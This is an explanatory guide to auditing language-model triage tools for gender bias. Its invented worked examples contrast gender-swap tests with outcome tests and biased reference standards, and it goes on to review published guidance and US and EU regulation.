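The steps below adapt the 2019 design to a model that outputs text. Several of them come from Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues' *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide for hospitals, insurers and regulators.

1. Name the decision and its target. "Helps with triage" is too vague. The decision might be who gets a rapid first assessment, and the target whether the patient has a condition that can't wait.
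2. List what stands in for the target. One list covers what the model learned to match, such as raters' preferences, and will usually have gaps because developers don't disclose everything. The other covers what the evaluation counts as a right answer, which the auditor can always find out.
3. Find a measure of health that depends less on past care. In one emergency department, doctors and experienced nurses listed the serious conditions they would not want to miss. Physicians and data scientists then turned the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes that they could look up.
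4. Compare women and men at the same output, using that measure.
5. Run a gender-swap test, and send each unchanged case at least twice to measure the noise.
6. Repeat all this after deployment, and again whenever the model or the prompt changes.

For each output k, such as "non-urgent", the fourth step checks whether

E[H | output = k, w] = E[H | output = k, m]

where H is the health measure, w stands for women and m for men. In triage the auditor should also compare miss rates, the shares of seriously ill women and men whom the model called non-urgent. Obermeyer and colleagues explain why the decision matters here. A rapid assessment is cheap, and a doctor can send a healthy patient back to the queue, so a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary check. Places on a care programme are scarce, and giving one to a patient who doesn't need it takes it from one who does, so equal need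 at the same score matters most there.

The emergency department in the third step used a rule-based triage system, not a language model. The system was much better at detecting the listed serious conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

### A model that never flips and still misses women

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort messages from patients with discomfort in the chest or upper body. Patients the model marks as urgent get an ECG and a blood test the same day. The hospital is willing to give patients a routine appointment only if their chance of a heart attack within 30 days is below 3%.

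In an invented hospital, an auditor swaps the patient's gender in 1,000 messages, and the model's urgency ratings never change. The word "woman" evidently has no effect on them. But the model calls a case urgent only when the patient mentions crushing chest pain, and among patients who go on to have heart attacks, a smaller share of women than men mention it.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks within 30 days | 500 | 500 |
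| Of these, model said urgent | 400 | 300 |
| Of these, model said non-urgent | 100 | 200 |
| All patients the model called non-urgent | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Heart attack rate among them | 2% | 4% |

The model misses 20% of men's heart attacks and 40% of women's. The swap test can't reveal this because changing "man" to "woman" doesn't change the symptoms described. Telling the model to ignore gender wouldn't help, since it already does. A better fix would be to make it give more weight to breathlessness, nausea and jaw pain in all patients, and then to repeat the outcome test.

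An auditor also has to decide how large a gap counts as a failure. Young and Matthews set their limits before running EQUITRIAGE, which is good practice, and accepted a difference of under 3 percentage points in hospital admission. That may be reasonable because admission is common. But this model would pass under the same limit for heart attacks among patients sent to a routine appointment, even though women's rate is double men's. For rare and serious outcomes, an auditor should also set a limit on the ratio between the two rates.

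### A difference that later outcomes justify

Suppose another model reads notes about patients over 65 with new back pain and advises either a same-day ultrasound scan or a routine appointment. The danger is an aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery that can burst and is more common in men. In 20% of cases, the model advises a scan when the note describes a man and an appointment when it describes a woman. It never does the reverse, and it gives the same advice each time it reads the same note. On the swap test alone, this model looks far worse than the one for chest pain.

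For three months, the hospital scans everyone with this complaint, whatever the model advises. It can't rely on aneurysm counts from existing records, because patients who had scans would have more diagnoses. The hospital also runs both versions of every patient's note through the model and groups the patients by the two answers.

| Model's advice | Men with an aneurysm | Women with an aneurysm |
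|---|---|---|
| Scan for both versions | 30 of 200 (15%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Scan for the male version only | 24 of 400 (6%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| Scan for neither version | 14 of 1,400 (1%) | 14 of 1,400 (1%) |

The advice given to patients in the middle row depended on their sex. The men had a 6% chance of an aneurysm and the women a 1% chance. If the hospital considers a scan worthwhile at 2%, the model was right to send those men for a scan and not those women. Women and men given the same advice also had aneurysms at the same rate, which was 9% among those sent for a scan and 1% among those not sent. A model that ignored sex would have either sent 400 more women for scans to find four aneurysms or missed 24 aneurysms in the men.

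If 24 of those 400 women had also had an aneurysm, the same flips would have been discrimination. The swap test gives identical results in both situations, so only the scans can tell them apart. (The men and women in the middle row still have different notes, and a careful auditor would check that they are similar in age and smoking history.)

### Reference standards that repeat clinicians' decisions

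Many published audits of triage models count a clinician's decision as the right answer. Young and Matthews state that "undertriage" in their paper means disagreement with the level a nurse recorded, not a bad outcome.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men all need triage level 2, but nurses gave it to only 800 of the women and 900 of the men and gave the rest level 3. A model that copies the nurses perfectly agrees with them on every patient, so its undertriage gap measured against their labels is zero. Measured against what patients need, it undertriages 20% of the women and 10% of the men. A model that rates every patient correctly agrees with the nurses on only 80% of the women and 90% of the men, so it appears to exaggerate women's urgency more often than men's.

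The Emergency Severity Index, the triage scale most American hospitals use, bases a patient's rating partly on how many resources the nurse expects the patient to use in the department. Obermeyer and colleagues rate the risk of bias as high because, among equally urgent patients, resource use varies with race and insurance. It could also vary with sex: if doctors order fewer heart tests for women, a nurse who correctly predicts this may rate a woman as less urgent.

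Doctors decide whom to admit to hospital, often knowing the triage level, so admission rates can hide differences in how ill patients are. Suppose that at level 3, 24% of women and 20% of men are seriously ill. If doctors admit half of the seriously ill women, 60% of the seriously ill men and nobody else, they admit 12% of each sex. An outcome test based on admission would then show no difference between the sexes, even though more of the women were seriously ill. For this reason, and because misplaced patients have only a small effect on the averages, EQUITRIAGE's similar admission rates don't prove that women and men at the same level were equally ill.

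The table compares measures an auditor of a chest pain model might use.

| Measure | What has to happen before it enters the record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's urgency level | A nurse judges the patient | Repeats any bias in triage |
| Hospital admission | A doctor decides to admit | Repeats any bias in admission |
| Heart attack diagnosis within 30 days | Somebody orders a test | Misses untested patients |
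| Death within 30 days | A death registry records it | Rare, and depends on treatment |
| Heart test in a random sample | The auditor arranges it | Expensive, so samples are small |

EQUITRIAGE's source data link emergency visits to intensive care transfers and to deaths up to a year after discharge. Deaths are a better test than admissions or intensive care transfers, which depend on a doctor's decision. Anyone repeating the audit could use the existing records to compare deaths among women and men whom a model put at the same triage level.

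The audit also left out 6,155 visits in which the patient went home before anyone saw them. That made sense for comparing the models with nurses, because these patients had no completed triage assessment. A hospital auditing a model in use should include these visits, because a patient whose rating is too low may wait so long that she leaves.

Agreement with clinicians is still worth reporting because it quickly exposes gross failures, such as a model that sends nearly everyone to resuscitation. But it can't show that a model is free of a bias the clinicians share.

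### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

Even a diagnosis made within 30 days depends on past care. In the chest pain example, suppose doctors detect 90% of men's heart attacks and 60% of women's. If the true rates among the non-urgent patients are 2% for men and 4% for women, the records will show 1.8% and 2.4%, and the gap will shrink from 2 points to 0.6. If the true rates were 2% and 3%, the records would show 1.8% for both.

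If women are undertested, records miss some of their illness, so equal recorded outcomes are weak evidence that a model treats women and men alike. A recorded gap to women's disadvantage is stronger evidence of unequal treatment, because missed diagnoses in women would have made the gap smaller. The same reasoning applies to any group an auditor expects to be undertested.

Obermeyer and colleagues advise checking several measures, but this helps only if the measures can be wrong for different reasons. Telephoning a random sample of non-urgent patients, or giving each of them an electrocardiogram, would add more information than another count of diagnoses.

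The model's advice can also change the outcome. Patients it rates as urgent get treatment that may prevent a heart attack, while those it rates as non-urgent get fewer tests, so their heart attacks are easier to miss. One solution is to run the model on incoming cases for a few months without showing clinicians its answers. The auditor then compares those answers with what happened to the patients. The outcomes will still reflect any bias in ordinary care, but the model won't have influenced them.

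### Different risks behind the same answer

"Non-urgent" covers a wide range of risks, and women and men may be spread differently across it. Suppose a model applies the hospital's 3% limit perfectly. Of the men it classifies as non-urgent, 90% have a risk of 0.5% and 10% have a risk of 2.5%, for an average of 0.7%. The women it classifies as non-urgent are older, and half of them have the 2.5% risk, so their average is 1.5%. The women's rate is about twice the men's even though the model classified every patient correctly.

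This explanation can't account for the model's decisions in the chest pain example. The women given routine appointments had an average risk of 4%, so at least some of them must have been above the 3% limit. Where a hospital has a clear limit, comparing each group's average with it is a useful check, although an average below the limit doesn't show that every patient was below it.

The limit is often unclear, so the auditor has to make the groups more alike. She can compare women and men of similar age and medical history. She can also run each case 20 times and group patients by how often the model says "urgent", which turns a yes-or-no answer into a rough score. But she can also adjust for too much. If nurses record women's pain as milder than it is, comparing only patients with the same recorded pain score hides part of the bias.

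### Rare events and small samples

If a model works well, serious outcomes are rare among the patients it classifies as non-urgent. The table shows how many patients of each sex an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. These numbers include only patients who received the same output from the model.

| Rate in men | Rate in women | Patients needed of each sex |
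|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | about 11,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.25% | about 141,000 |

A busy emergency department could detect the first difference within months. Detecting the third would require combined data from many hospitals. Counting any condition on a list of emergencies, instead of only heart attacks, raises the number of events, but a model that misses heart attacks in women and burst appendixes in men could then appear fair overall.

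If the sample is too small, the auditor should report the range of differences consistent with the data. "No significant difference" in 300 patients may be compatible with a death rate twice as high in women as in men. The gender-swap test helps here because it compares each case with a copy in which only the patient's gender is changed, so a few thousand pairs can reveal a small change in advice long before anyone could detect its effect on health.

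### Free-text answers and overridden advice

A chatbot may tell a patient to book an appointment, drink more water and go to hospital if the pain gets worse. To compare outcomes among patients who got the same advice, the auditor has to sort answers like this into categories. The auditor should write the coding rules before looking at any outcomes. One possible rule is to code the earliest care that the answer recommends unconditionally. Two people who can't see the patient's gender should code each answer. If they often disagree about a category, it is probably too vague for an outcome test.

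Clinicians also overrule models. Medicare is piloting AI in six states to help decide which treatments to approve in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a personal site, reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share approved rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. An auditor who saw only the AI's answers would have greatly overestimated the number of refusals, while the final decisions alone would have revealed little about the AI.

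Clinicians who override a model's advice can create a gender gap that the model doesn't have. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, some with a computer's estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for poorer ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. Doctors might likewise trust a "non-urgent" label more readily when the patient is a woman. A hospital should therefore log both the model's advice and the clinician's decision, and run the outcome test on each. If women and men who receive the same advice fare equally, but those who receive the same final decision don't, the hospital should examine the overrides first.

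### Published guidance

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* is the closest published guide to the procedure above. In its four stages, an organisation lists its algorithms and puts a senior person in charge of the list, screens each one for bias, retrains or drops the biased ones, and sets up regular audits and documentation to prevent future bias. Its most useful point is that no automated check can reveal a bad label, because somebody has to say what the algorithm ought to predict. Automated checks only compare a model with the target it was given.

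Some of Obermeyer and colleagues' auditing advice fits language models poorly. They define an algorithm as quantitative information that informs a decision, which would leave out a chatbot's written advice. They suggest searching health records for fields with names like "score" or "risk", but a doctor who pastes notes into a chat window may not create such a field. They prefer to repair a model by retraining it on a better label, which a hospital that rents a language model usually can't do. The hospital can instead change the prompt, supply a missing medical fact, or stop using the model for the complaint in question.

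Wang and colleagues offer a checklist of 11 questions about six sources of bias. These include whether the training data resemble the hospital's patients, whether inputs are missing more often for one group, and whether users might read the same output differently for different patients. A buyer can put these questions to a vendor before any patient is at risk. The answers may be discouraging, since the team looked for studies comparing how well four common readmission models worked for Black and white patients and found none. The checklist is useful for identifying where bias might arise, but it can't measure differences between groups.

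Equity question sets are the best-known tool made specifically for language models. EquityMedQA, which Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues published in 2024, contains seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers about health. People with different backgrounds then rate the model's answers. This can catch a false claim about women's biology that both a swap test and an outcome test would miss. But the questions are not tied to actual patients, so the reference standard is again human judgement. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their tools are not enough to show whether a system makes health outcomes fairer.

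For a model that sorts patients, a hospital could sensibly go through the checklist with the vendor first, then run question sets and swap tests before launch, and begin the outcome test during a silent trial. Only the outcome test compares the model with patients' health, so a hospital short of staff should prioritize it.

### What outsiders can test

Unlike the 2019 team, an outside auditor of a commercial language model seldom has the label, but an outcome test doesn't require it.

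Anyone who can send the model text can run a gender-swap test. Researchers with approved access to de-identified hospital records can also give the model past cases and compare its advice with what later happened to the patients. The Boston records used in EQUITRIAGE cover about 425,000 emergency visits from 2011 to 2019. An audit on such data is fast and inexpensive, but it covers one hospital, and the patients' outcomes reflect the care they got at the time.

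Past records may also lack information the model would see in practice. Young and Matthews note that their case descriptions omit a patient's appearance, breathing effort and ability to walk, and they describe their study as a test of rating written cases, not of triage. Outsiders also can't see a hospital's prompt, any overrides of the model, or how patients responded to its advice unless someone at the hospital keeps those records and is willing to share them.

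### American anti-discrimination law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Kulik and Eckerle (2024) quote the regulation that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals and other organisations that the law covers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure sex or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

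The regulation covers software and even paper flowcharts for triage (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*). It doesn't cover tools unrelated to clinical decisions, such as those for scheduling or automated billing codes (McDermott Will & Emery, *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*). A letter from HHS, the federal health department, confirms that the rule prescribes no specific steps for finding the risk. The rule also doesn't specify how often to check. A hospital could probably satisfy it with much less than the six steps above.

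A more basic weakness is that the duty to identify risky tools depends on their inputs, whereas label bias can arise without any protected characteristic among them, as it did in the 2019 algorithm, which did not use race. A language model that reads ordinary notes will nearly always receive the patient's sex, but it is less clear whether a pronoun in free text counts as an input that "measures" sex. The general ban on discrimination applies either way, but a hospital that removed gender from the prompt might wrongly conclude that it had nothing left to check.

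In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, and the department will not enforce those protections for transgender patients. The rest of the regulation remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), which does not list the section on decision support tools among the void provisions. Hospitals therefore still have these duties about women and men.

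It is less certain how the government would treat a model like the one for chest pain, which gives women and men the same answers but harms women more. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for such unintended effects, known as disparate impact, under its rules for Title VI, a separate civil rights law that covers race, colour and national origin but not sex. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) points out that the change applies only to Title VI, but also cites a presidential order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Regulators may now be more interested in a gap in a swap test, where the model treats two otherwise identical patients differently, than in a gap in outcomes, even though a gap in outcomes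 can do more harm.

### Disclosure rules in the United States and Europe

A separate set of American rules helps with the second step of an audit, finding out what data a model was trained on. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool they supply. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended use, known risks, training data and external validation. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a leaflet from the federal office for health IT, encouraged doctors to ask their managers and developers to show them these attributes.

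That requirement is about to end. The office published a rule on 28 October 2026 that removes it, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, gives the effective date as 28 December. Hospitals can therefore still ask for the information under the old rule in early December. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" and that the work of producing them discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic responds that their main readers were the hospital committees that buy and monitor software. That seems right, since a description of training data is more useful to an auditor than to a nurse during a shift.

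Hospitals will have to get the same information through their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking, at purchase and with every update, for details of training data, validation and monitoring. For a gender audit, the contract should also require separate test results for women and men, notice before the model changes, and permission to keep the model's answers and link them to later outcomes. Large hospitals may be able to insist on these terms, but small ones will have less bargaining power.

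The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine training and test data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and hospitals will have to monitor the systems in use. European lawmakers have moved to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, so for now hospitals there should ask for the same terms in their contracts.
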